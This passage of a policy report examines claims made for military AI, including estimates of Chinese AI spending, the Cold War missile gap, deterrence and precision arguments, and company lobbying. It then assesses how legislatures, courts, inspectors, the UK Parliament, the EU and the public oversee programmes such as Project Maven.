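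These comparisons were misleading. Jamieson's figure was a total for AI systems in China, which appears to include spending by companies and cities as well as the government. The $4 billion was the research budget of one American department. Nobody outside the Air Force could check Jamieson's figure, because she did not publish her method.

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) of Georgetown University's CSET made an estimate that others could check. For civilian research, they took the Chinese finance ministry's totals for 2018 and used grant records and calls for proposals to estimate AI's share.

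Spending on military research was harder to estimate because China does not publish a budget for it. The ministry's total for science and technology included 308.8 billion yuan with no stated purpose. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of this was military, which they thought very unlikely, and that about 60 per cent of it paid for research and development. They also assumed that 1 to 10 per cent of that research was on AI, which gave an upper limit of about 19 billion yuan, or $2.7 billion.

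| Chinese government AI research in 2018 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian basic research | $0.09bn | $0.29bn |
| Civilian applied research and development | $1.6bn | $5.4bn |
| Military research and development | $0.3bn | $2.7bn |
| Total | $2.0bn | $8.4bn |

Acharya and Arnold had little confidence in the individual figures and asked readers to treat them only as rough orders of magnitude. They were much more confident that the Chinese government was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, which advises the US government, was more cautious. It found $138 million of AI spending in three Chinese funding programmes, compared with $211 million to $452 million using CSET's method. It concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the Chinese government's wider spending on non-military AI research.

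Other people concluded from Jamieson's forecast that the Chinese government was outspending the American government many times over. CSET disproved that conclusion. Its highest figure for Chinese military AI research in 2018 is lower than the $4 billion the Pentagon planned for 2020. CSET's figures do not disprove the forecast itself, because they measure something else.

But China's effort was not small. According to the South China Morning Post, a later CSET study of more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts estimated that the Chinese military spent $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year on AI-related technology, which could equal or exceed comparable Pentagon spending. An official could reasonably have used these numbers to warn Congress about China.

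### The missile gap

The best-documented case of American threat inflation is the missile gap, the imaginary Soviet lead that drove the missile race of the late 1950s. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes a frank 1968 account by the intelligence official Howard Stoertz.

| Date of the US estimate | Soviet long-range missile force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could reach 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
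| February 1960 | Probably 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

Even the last estimate was too high. Stoertz's explanation applies well to military AI. American analysts knew that the Soviet missile worked because they could watch its tests, but they could not see most of the places where it might be deployed. They therefore asked how many missiles the Soviets could build and how useful the missiles would be to them, and concluded that there would soon be a lot. They also reasoned, sensibly, that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean that none had been deployed, so finding nothing could not lower the estimate. The analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed them.

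Self-interest may have made the errors worse. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, often gave higher estimates than the other agencies, while the Army often gave lower ones. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the September estimate and notes that the head of Air Force intelligence still disagreed with it because he thought the Soviet Union had had about 50 launchers in mid-1961. But the CIA had no missile programme to protect, and the estimates it led were also several times too high, since even honest analysts can exaggerate a threat if they have to give a number without enough evidence.

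The estimates were secret, but politicians knew roughly what was in them. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* describes how John Kennedy made the missile gap a major issue in his presidential campaign and blamed the Eisenhower administration for it. The estimates were corrected the year after he won.

### Threats that proved real

The September 1961 estimate that ended the missile gap also confirmed that American analysts had been right about Soviet medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for them, most within range of NATO countries in Europe. A West German who dismissed all talk of Soviet missiles as American propaganda would have been badly wrong.

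The long-range missiles also arrived, but later. A later estimate in the State Department's records put the number of Soviet launchers at 205 to 235 in mid-1964, and by 1972 there were about 1,500. The United States had built up its own force much faster, so the Soviet build-up may have been partly a response to the American one. If so, the mistaken fear that a large Soviet force already existed might have helped to create it.

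Governments also underestimate their rivals. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Estimates of China's total military spending have erred in both directions. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025), which does much of its work for the US military, put the 2020 figure at about $500 billion, nearly double the estimate by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Others have claimed that China spends nearly $700 billion a year. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) rejects that claim and puts the 2024 figure at $471 billion, which is still almost twice China's official budget for 2025.

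### Deterrence

To show that military AI deters war, a government would need evidence that a rival wanted to attack but held back because of the AI. Such evidence is almost impossible to get while the rival's archives are closed.

Defence officials and executives claim that new military technology helps prevent war. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan for an earlier AI programme, promised new defences that could "diminish the likelihood of major conflict". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) quotes Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, who calls investment in defence technology critical to deterring "unnecessary wars". Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, goes further and says that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China. Deterrence has no agreed measure that could support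 the word "empirically", and the United States and China have not gone to war.

Strong armed forces have probably prevented some wars, but a country does not always need a lead to deter an attack. It can do so if it can do enough damage in return, even if its rival could do more. In September 1961 the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles, yet the American estimate described its 10 to 25 launchers as a grave threat to a number of US cities.

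A lead can also make a rival take risks. In 1962, when the United States was well ahead in long-range missiles, the Soviet Union secretly put medium-range missiles in Cuba, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Many historians think the Soviet Union did this partly to quickly make up for its shortage of long-range missiles.

The deterrence argument is therefore stronger for AI that helps a country's forces survive and respond to an attack than for a general lead in AI. For example, software that protects air bases against drones makes attacking them less attractive without threatening anyone. Hegseth's Project Grant seems to have a different aim. According to the memo, it will replace "static postures and speculation" with pressure whose results the Pentagon can interpret. A rival under that pressure might back down, but it might also conclude that an attack was coming.

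### Precision and soldiers' lives

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has promised that experimental drones will make combat cheaper and "put fewer people in the line of fire", as Toh and Ayoub report. The second claim is plainly true for a single mission, since a drone can crash without killing a pilot, but it is less clear for a whole war. If drones are cheap and no pilot's life is at stake, commanders may use them for missions they would never have given to a pilot. On those missions, the drones bring a military benefit but save no lives on their own side.

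Testing the claim that AI makes force more precise requires comparing similar strikes with and without it, including how often they hit the wrong target. Military leaders credit Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing drone and satellite images, with greatly reducing the time needed to find and strike targets. This is evidence that AI makes strikes faster, which can increase the total harm even if accuracy improves. Suppose an army strikes 100 targets a week and 10 per cent are mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army strike 1,000 targets a week, mistakes rise from 10 to 50 a week.

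Toh and Ayoub report that American start-ups sent Ukraine autonomous drones that made errors, were hard to repair and could not cope with fairly basic jamming. They also report that in Gaza, inaccurate intelligence from AI contributed to Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. These cases show that AI does not guarantee precision. But soldiers without AI also hit the wrong people, and nobody has published a good comparison, so we cannot conclude that AI is worse.

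The January strategy makes little use of the argument that AI will make warfare more humane. Hegseth wants AI to make the armed forces "more lethal and efficient", and the word "civilian" appears only in a reference to the Pentagon's own employees. The argument is more common in statements meant to persuade the public than in this set of orders to the military.

### Economic benefits and Strategic Computing

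Governments in Britain and elsewhere speak of a "defence dividend", meaning that military spending can also create jobs and new industries. Good precedents include the defence contracts that supported Silicon Valley's early semiconductor companies, and the DARPA-funded research that led to the internet and to Apple's assistant Siri. Bego's Chatham House paper adds the example of Israel, whose AI industry ranks seventh in the world by some measures, although its economy ranks only 29th.

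A list of successes cannot show that military research is a good way to help the economy, because it leaves out what the same money could have achieved in civilian research. The economic argument is also weaker for AI than it was for semiconductors, because commercial laboratories now develop most new AI and armed forces adapt it. The argument may be stronger in Europe than in the United States. Bego notes that European start-ups struggle to raise enough money to grow, and a defence ministry could be the large early customer they lack.

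DARPA justified its Strategic Computing programme on both military and economic grounds. In its plan of October 1983, it expected the programme to cost about $600 million over its first five years and to increase "our national security and our economic strength". The plan described crewless vehicles that would carry out long-distance reconnaissance and attack missions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* puts the programme's eventual size at a billion dollars over ten years.

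Official justifications can be unreliable even when nobody lies, as DARPA's promotion of the programme shows. Robert Kahn, who led DARPA's computing research, was reluctant to promise particular applications because he thought research results were too uncertain, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, this was a large part of why Cooper succeeded in Washington. The programme promised the Army a robotic vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots and the Navy a system for managing battles. Kahn's description of the research was probably more accurate, but it gave the services much less reason to support the programme.

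Supporters also presented Strategic Computing as an answer to Japan. In the early 1980s Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason, and many in the West feared that Japan would take over the computer industry. *Project START* lists research programmes in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe that began in response. Yet the summary of DARPA's plan does not mention Japan and refers instead to holding off "larger forces", which in 1983 meant mainly the Soviet army. Japan was an American ally, so fear of its computers was a reason for an industrial policy, and the Soviet threat made it possible to run that policy through the Defense Department.

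The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without the commercial breakthrough that Americans had feared. Unlike the missile gap, the Japanese project was real and public, and observers knew roughly what it cost, but they overestimated its chance of success. Strategic Computing did not achieve machine intelligence either. Some of the systems that DARPA imagined in 1983 now exist, which supports its view that the research was worth starting, but not the claim that the United States had to hurry because of Japan.

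### Democratic standards

Some defenders of military AI argue that if democracies do not lead, authoritarian states will decide how armies use it. This is a good reason only if democracies have standards that they follow themselves, and if leading in the technology makes other countries more likely to adopt those standards.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the board that helped write the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI in 2019. But Hegseth titled the section on responsible AI in his strategy memo "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and he ordered the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing guidance into line with the memo. A month later, the United States declined to endorse the declaration on responsible military AI that 45 countries supported at A Coruña.

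The best evidence for the second condition comes from China. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* suggests that American influence could help to spread safer practices, because Chinese specialists treat the US military as a model. If that is right, American standards and shortcuts both matter a great deal. Chinese officers who study the January strategy will learn that the United States considers delay more dangerous than unreliable AI.

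China also claims to be the responsible country. In a 2021 position paper for the UN, it urged countries to be prudent with military AI and not to seek absolute military advantage. Its refusal to endorse the last two summit declarations casts doubt on this claim. Neither country's record gives others much reason to accept that it should write the rules.

### What companies and investors gain

Companies that sell military AI have an obvious motive to exaggerate threats, but that does not prove that they have done so or that officials believed them. There is good evidence that they try to influence the government, fairly good evidence that they have helped to change how it buys technology, and weak evidence that they have changed what it believes about China or Russia.

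The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine AI companies with Pentagon business and found that their spending on defence lobbying rose over a decade from about $650,000 to $7.7 million a year. Between 2022 and 2024, donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon rose by about 60 per cent. Older contractors still spend more. Toh and Ayoub found that Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million on lobbying in 2025 and Palantir $4.4 million. But Lockheed earned $76 billion from defence contracts that year and Palantir $903 million, so Palantir spent about 30 times as much on lobbying for each dollar of defence revenue, though some of its lobbying probably concerned its other business.

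The companies have got much of what they asked for on buying rules. Schmidt, Sankar and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all urged the Pentagon to make more use of "Other Transaction" agreements, which avoid many normal contracting rules. In 2025 Hegseth made these agreements a preferred way to buy software. The idea also came from within the Pentagon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes how Lauren Dailey, a Pentagon procurement specialist, found a provision in a 2016 law that let the department move such agreements straight from prototype to production. She wanted to attract companies that saw the Pentagon as an unimportant customer.

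Some government advisers on defence AI have also had a financial interest in AI. Schmidt chaired a national commission on AI that called for more military spending on the technology while his venture capital firm was investing in AI start-ups. Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law in 2021. This was a serious conflict of interest, because Schmidt had great influence and money at stake. The recommendations may still have been right, and both parties in Congress supported them.

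Investors depend even more on future military budgets. In 2026 a funding round valued Anduril at $60 billion, about 66 times its defence revenue for the previous year. That valuation makes sense only if sales grow enormously. *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues that companies with this kind of backing are pushing AI weapons forward despite unanswered questions about cost and risk. Sankar's writing combines a warning with a sales pitch. In 2024 he described the United States as in a "state of undeclared emergency" and called for faster, less regulated purchasing, which would help Palantir.

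Officials were warning about Chinese AI before most technology companies had much to gain from the warning, which counts against the idea that companies invented the threat. The Pentagon announced the Third Offset in 2014, when much of Silicon Valley wanted little to do with it, and Defense Secretary Ash Carter went to Stanford the next year to win the technology companies back. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract after its employees protested. The $70 billion figure came from a general, and MIT Technology Review cites a report that the Pentagon was using fear of China to recruit technology companies. The companies now repeat the warning to a government that already believes it, so their effect on that belief is hard to measure.

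## What can legislatures, courts and inspectors see and decide?

When a government claims that a rival is ahead or that a new system will save lives, citizens can rely on the claim only if someone outside the programme can check it and act on the result. In the United States this job falls mainly to government lawyers, Congress, the courts and inspectors general, who audit federal departments from within. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues that AI makes all of their work harder.

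### The double black box

Officials classify much of what national security agencies do, so outsiders cannot see how the agencies reach decisions. Often, neither the users nor the programmers of an AI system can tell why it made a particular recommendation. Deeks calls this combination a "double black box" and argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that even officials inside the agencies cannot fully understand how AI shaped their decisions.

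Government lawyers review many operations before they happen. A lawyer who doubts that a man in a photograph is a militant can ask the analyst for reasons. Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, explains that this is harder with an algorithm, because the lawyer may not know which factors the system weighs, or whether a contractor trained it on data the government had no right to collect. Some laws and treaties assume that a person will make a certain judgement, so it is unclear whether a machine may make it. Lawyers also lose influence to engineers, who choose what the system prioritises.

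Congress depends on the agencies for most of its information. According to *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, legislators may not know, for example, how much autonomy a weapon had, why it failed, or whether officials used AI to write an important intelligence report. So they may not realise that an incident needs investigating. Many also have little wish to investigate, because both parties see AI as essential to competition with China.

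Courts seldom hear cases about military operations, and when they do, they usually defer to the government. Observers of a drone strike often cannot tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If AI helped to choose the target, the person at fault could also be an engineer, a contractor or whoever supplied the data. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance is a partial exception, because the government has to apply to it. Deeks expects its judges to ask about an AI system's training data and error rates, but Patel doubts that they will unless Congress requires the government to supply this information.

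Inspectors general can demand records and interview staff, but they need experts who can assess a model. They also need protection from the officials they investigate. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others for reasons unrelated to AI, which weakened this check.

Deeks's account is mostly a forecast. Her best example of lawyers misunderstanding a technical system predates modern AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood the National Security Agency's surveillance tools and misdescribed them to the surveillance court. At a discussion of the book, the law professor Martin Lederman asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret methods intelligence agencies already use. According to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*,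 Lederman also said that intelligence staff under Trump have to tell the president what he wants to hear or lose their jobs. If so, even a fully transparent algorithm would not restore the lawyers' independence.

### Deeks's remedies

Deeks mainly proposes a framework statute, a law that would set general limits on high-risk AI in national security. It would follow the American law on covert action, under which the president must approve operations in writing and inform the intelligence committees. The statute would prohibit AI in nuclear command and control. Congress would also receive notice of certain decisions about AI, much as the War Powers Resolution requires the president to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities.

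She would also create a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent staff, and an expert board with access to classified information. The military would explain publicly why it uses AI, how it tests its systems and how it complies with international law. Without a new law, the government could have several agencies review high-risk tools, using a process like the one President Obama created for targeted killings.

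Patel supports more reporting to Congress but notes that these reporting models suit events with a clear beginning. A covert operation starts on a particular day, whereas targeting software may run all the time. At the rate Ukraine's Avengers system flagged targets in 2024, a notice for each one would have meant more than 600,000 notices a year. Congress would have to specify which decisions must be reported, such as using a system in a new war or removing a step at which a person confirms the target.

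It is also unclear what Congress should receive. Legislators could ask for training data, test cases or a simulation, but Patel questions whether they and their staff could evaluate them. Marijan cites a similar warning from the researchers Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford that transparency produces accountability only if people have the motivation and skill to use it. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and a joint committee with expert staff would replace some of the expertise it lost.

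Public explanations may be too general to be useful. Patel's better precedent is the surveillance court. Congress required the government to review the court's most important opinions for release, and the published versions showed how some secret programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules. Patel suggests a similar review for the secret lists of high-impact AI uses that agencies already have to keep. This proposal is the most practical of these ideas, because the documents exist and officials could remove the sensitive parts.

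The expert board would need more protection than its likely model, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed three members. Patel also wants Congress to set minimum staffing for oversight offices within agencies. Each agency's chief AI officer currently has to both promote AI and check that it is safe, and these duties can conflict.

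### Project Maven from launch to use

Project Maven shows where Congress can intervene in a programme. The deputy defence secretary created it with a memo in April 2017, and by the end of that year its software was analysing drone video from the Middle East. Congress passed the defence spending law for the project's first full budget cycle, the 2018 fiscal year, in March 2018, when the software was already in use.

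| Stage | What happened | What Congress sees | What Congress can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | A memo created a pilot project | Briefings and requests to move money | Refuse to move the money |
| Budget | Maven became a long-term programme with its own funding | Budget documents, some of them classified | Cut or add money, or attach conditions |
| Contract | Palantir won several contracts, one worth up to $1.275 billion | Supplier and value, with the terms if it asks | Change purchasing law or request an audit |
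| Testing | The military measured how well Maven recognised targets | Reports on programmes that the testing office covers | Withhold money until tests are complete |
| Use | US forces used it to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen | Reports on operations, with no regular account of AI's part | Hold hearings or restrict uses by law |

Congress's greatest power is over the budget. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on the Maven Smart System, which combines the military's data and helps select targets. That is almost three times what it originally budgeted in 2024. Legislators can refuse the increase. But in 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which can classify its AI spending, took over part of Maven. Fewer legislators can see the details of classified spending, and the public may see none.

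Information about performance is harder to get. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven's tools correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent in snow, while soldiers did so 84 per cent of the time. The software may have improved since then. A legislator deciding whether to expand the programme would need this kind of comparison, which the public got from journalists.

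The 2024 presidential memorandum that requires the secret lists of AI uses appears to cover systems that only identify targets, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive the memorandum's safeguards if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Each waiver lasts a year, and the officer can renew it indefinitely. The memorandum does not require reports to Congress on whether agencies comply.

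If the system can also fire, the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy applies instead. It requires senior review of some weapons before development and again before fielding, but officials can waive this for "urgent military need". Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about each waiver and give its reasons. Congress therefore learns more when a weapon goes without review than when targeting software goes without its safeguards, although bad targeting advice can kill just as many people. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that such software has escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly assume it leaves human judgement intact.

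Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes requiring certification that AI systems meet standards for reliability and oversight before the Pentagon awards a contract, arguing that design choices largely determine how well people can supervise a system in use. Certification would give Congress evidence while it could still refuse the money. But suppliers often update software like Maven's, so a certificate would soon be out of date unless major updates required a new one.

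### Faster buying and weaker safeguards

In November 2025 the Pentagon began overhauling its purchasing to put it on a "wartime footing" and accept more risk. Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center in March 2026, found that the overhaul was removing controls from a system that already had many gaps.

One of those controls is a 1962 law that requires suppliers to certify their costs when there is too little competition to keep prices down. It originally applied to contracts above $100,000, or about $1 million in today's money. In 2025 Congress raised the threshold to $10 million. Products that count as "commercial" are exempt. The Pentagon has used this exemption for Maven licences and Anduril's naval drones, even though the military needs features that few civilian customers would buy.

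About half of the Pentagon's "Other Transaction" agreements, the flexible contracts it prefers for new technology, go to groups of companies that bid together. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that this limits what legislators can learn about who receives the awards and which technologies the money funds.

Some suppliers help set the tests. The Pentagon relied on Scale AI, which sells it language models, to develop a framework for testing military uses of such models. In September 2025 an army memo described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The army could not control what users saw or did. It says it fixed the problems immediately, so its internal checks worked in this case. Toh and Ayoub add company secrecy to Deeks's two problems and call the result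 a "triple black box".

They also criticise a change in the autonomous weapons policy. The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimise failures such as unintended attacks on civilians. The 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence". No test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, so the new wording may be more accurate. The larger problem is that the policy does not define how much confidence is sufficient.

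The Brennan Center has stronger evidence that controls are missing than that their absence causes harm. Its examples of overcharging concern spare parts and helicopter engines, not AI. Patel also works there, so the two sources are not independent. Congress is partly responsible for the gaps because it raised the cost threshold. The Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* describes an annual defence bill that would remove more cost disclosures and testing requirements. Some legislators defended such changes as a way to encourage innovation. Deeks's remedies depend on Congress wanting more oversight than these changes suggest.

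### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, partly because it was not getting the information it needed about new weapons. The office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel (Breaking Defense, 2025). He said an internal review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office*, 2025).

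| | Before the cuts | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Weapons programmes per post | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The numbers of posts come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The ratios use its counts of programmes under the office's oversight, which were 265 in 2024 and 173 in 2025. The ratios understate the change because Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support. Work on one support contract stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months.

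Staff told GAO that they had to cover weapons outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws. They also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route. GAO documents a clear loss of capacity, but the warnings about flawed weapons come from staff at the office that was cut back.

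Congress responded to the cuts in its defence policy law for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. The law sets no minimum budget or staffing level, so the Pentagon decides what is enough. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of the armed services committees complained that the Pentagon had still given them no analysis to justify the cuts. The Pentagon had also taken the office's unclassified annual reports off its website.

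### The House of Lords inquiry

In Britain, a House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 studying AI in weapons. It concluded that autonomous weapons need "democratic endorsement", which would require a better-informed public and a larger role for Parliament, according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023). The table compares some of the committee's recommendations with the Ministry of Defence's replies in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

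| Recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| Define autonomous weapons | No, because others might use a definition to argue for a ban |
| Publish annual spending on defence AI | Very hard to calculate, but officials are looking for a better method |
| Give Parliament enough time and information | Agreed, with "appropriate mechanisms" for classified programmes |
| Engage with the public | Ministry consults experts and interest groups, but seldom the public at large |
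| Open up the ministry's AI ethics panel | Will publish its minutes, membership and terms of reference |
| Seek a ban on AI in nuclear command | Will keep human political control, but does not rule out AI |

The ministry compared measuring its AI spending to pricing the AI inside a smartphone. The comparison is fair, though the Pentagon has published a rough figure for autonomous systems. The ministry's refusal to define autonomous weapons is harder to defend. Campaigners might well use a definition in the way the ministry fears, but without one, Parliament cannot ask how many such weapons Britain has or whether they follow government policy.

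When the Lords debated the government's reply in April 2024, the committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, gave it qualified praise. According to Hansard (2024), he said the government accepted the importance of parliamentary accountability but made no apparent effort to show how it would work. Lord Houghton, a committee member who declared advisory roles with three companies interested in defence AI, thought lethal force on the battlefield was already "remarkably well regulated", at least in the armed forces of "more civilised societies". His point concerns how soldiers use a weapon and does not settle who should decide whether to develop one.

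The committee could take evidence and obtain a public reply, but it could not block a programme. The clearest result was a promise of more openness about the ethics panel. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* said the reply merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen. Britain has since changed government, and *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the new government has increased its ambitions for military AI.

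### European Union rules

The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, whoever develops them. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must still follow the Act for the civilian version. A military system loses its exemption if the police start using it. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so national parliaments have to oversee purely military systems.

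The European Defence Fund has its own ethics checks for the roughly €8 billion it can spend between 2021 and 2027. Its founding regulation forbids support for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people. Applicants first assess their own projects. The European Commission then screens the proposals with help from independent experts and can impose conditions or reject them.

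These checks happen before the money is spent, which is an advantage over an inquiry into a finished weapon. But they start with the applicant's own account, and they cover a research proposal, not the product that a national army may buy years later. The European Parliament helps set the fund's overall budget, while the Commission and representatives of the member states decide the annual programmes.

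### China and Russia

No legislature or court in China is known to have reviewed a military AI programme. The Communist Party controls the armed forces through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The National People's Congress votes on a budget that gives defence spending as a single total, and it has never rejected a government budget.

China has internal checks, mainly on corruption and loyalty. Li Shangfu, who ran weapons procurement before he became defence minister, lost his post in 2023, and the party expelled him the next year for bribery. Such an investigation can expose a corrupt contract or a weapon that does not work, but it does not let anyone outside the leadership question whether the weapon is a good idea.

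Russia's parliament votes on the defence budget, but much of it is classified, and President Putin's supporters hold a large majority. Prosecutors have pursued senior defence officials for corruption, and in 2025 a court sentenced Timur Ivanov, a former deputy minister, to 13 years in prison. A law passed in March 2022 punishes people who "discredit" the armed forces, so criticising a programme in public is dangerous.

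Lord Houghton warned that rules would constrain Britain in ways that would not trouble many of its potential enemies. Western programmes do face more obstacles, but some of those obstacles improve weapons. The corruption cases suggest that a lack of outside scrutiny has led to wasted money and less reliable forces in China and Russia.

### Elections and closed committees

Defenders of the present system say that elected governments already have the public's consent, and that committees meeting in private can examine whatever has to stay secret. These arguments have some merit, since voters choose leaders to make military decisions and an enemy could exploit some technical details.

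But an election is weak evidence of consent to a programme that voters have never heard of. Closed briefings also have limits, especially on technical subjects. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret surveillance programme and then wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that because he could not consult his staff, he could not fully evaluate the programme or endorse it. He kept a copy of the letter in a safe, and the programme continued.

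The UK Parliament has no suitable committee to scrutinise some of Britain's most secret defence work. At a hearing in 2026, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee (PAC) said the PAC had recommended a committee for sensitive spending more than two years earlier. According to the UK Defence Journal, the PAC has complained that Parliament gets too little information about the nuclear programme, which cost £10.9 billion in 2024–25, or 18 per cent of the defence budget. Parliament would find defence AI spending even harder to follow, because Britain publishes no total for it.

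Closed committees are therefore the right place to examine technical details, as long as members can bring expert staff. They are a poor substitute for public debate on general rules, such as whether a person must confirm every target. Governments can discuss those rules openly without telling an enemy how to defeat a weapon.

### Programmes that oversight changed or stopped

Legislatures and inspectors have changed or stopped military programmes, usually because of cost, visible failure or public alarm. There is no well-documented case of them doing so after examining how an AI model reached its results.

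The Sergeant York, an American anti-aircraft gun with a computer to track and rank targets, had cost about $1.8 billion by 1985. That year, realistic, independent tests convinced Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that it was not worth the money, and he cancelled it. The army wanted the gun and had reason to play down the test results.

The army's augmented reality headset is a more recent example. It made many soldiers feel ill in tests, a problem people could notice without understanding the headset's AI. Congress rejected a request for about $400 million to buy up to 6,900 headsets and allowed $40 million for an improved version. Anduril took over the project from Microsoft in 2025.

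In Germany, the parliament's budget committee has to approve large defence contracts. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then part of the governing coalition, refused to support arming the country's Heron TP drones because they wanted more public debate. The committee approved the weapons 16 months later, in April 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine.

The case closest to current AI research is Total Information Awareness, a DARPA project to find terrorists by searching for patterns in huge amounts of personal data. After a public outcry over privacy, Congress cut off its funding in 2003 and closed the office that ran it. But a classified part of the same spending law allowed work on some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that parts of the project had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency, under new names.

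## What say do citizens, researchers and company staff have?

Legislators can refuse to fund a military AI programme, but people outside government usually learn about one only after it has begun. A government informs them when it explains what a programme is for, and consults them when it asks for their views before deciding. It gives them power only if the decision cannot go ahead without their agreement. A ministry can hold public meetings and still do what it had planned, so the test of influence is whether the decision changed.

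### What people think of military AI

In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people about six military uses of AI, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch chose uses that differed in whether they involved killing and in how much the AI did by itself (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026).

| | AI informs a decision | AI makes recommendations during operations | AI acts alone |
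|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies potential targets for air strikes | Suggests ways to attack during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

People rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The average was above the midpoint of 4 for every use in every country, except that Britons gave an average of 3.89 to the system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system was the least popular use in all nine countries.

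People's opinion of AI in general best predicted their views on its military uses. Those who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher were on average 0.45 points more favourable to military uses, after allowing for their other views. Each extra point of willingness to use military force added 0.17 points. Feelings about particular rivals mattered even less. In Finland, Italy and Spain, people who completely distrusted Russia were only about 0.3 points more favourable to military AI than those who completely trusted Russia. Trust in China made no clear difference in any country.

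Unexpectedly, people who saw greater dangers in AI were slightly more favourable to military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may reason, as states do in a security dilemma, that going without a powerful technology is dangerous if rivals have it. But people who see large risks may simply consider AI important, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

These answers are not consent to any real programme, because the six questions left out cost, secrecy and the chance of an arms race. The fully autonomous system was also described as a defence system, which is easier to accept than a weapon that searches for people to kill.

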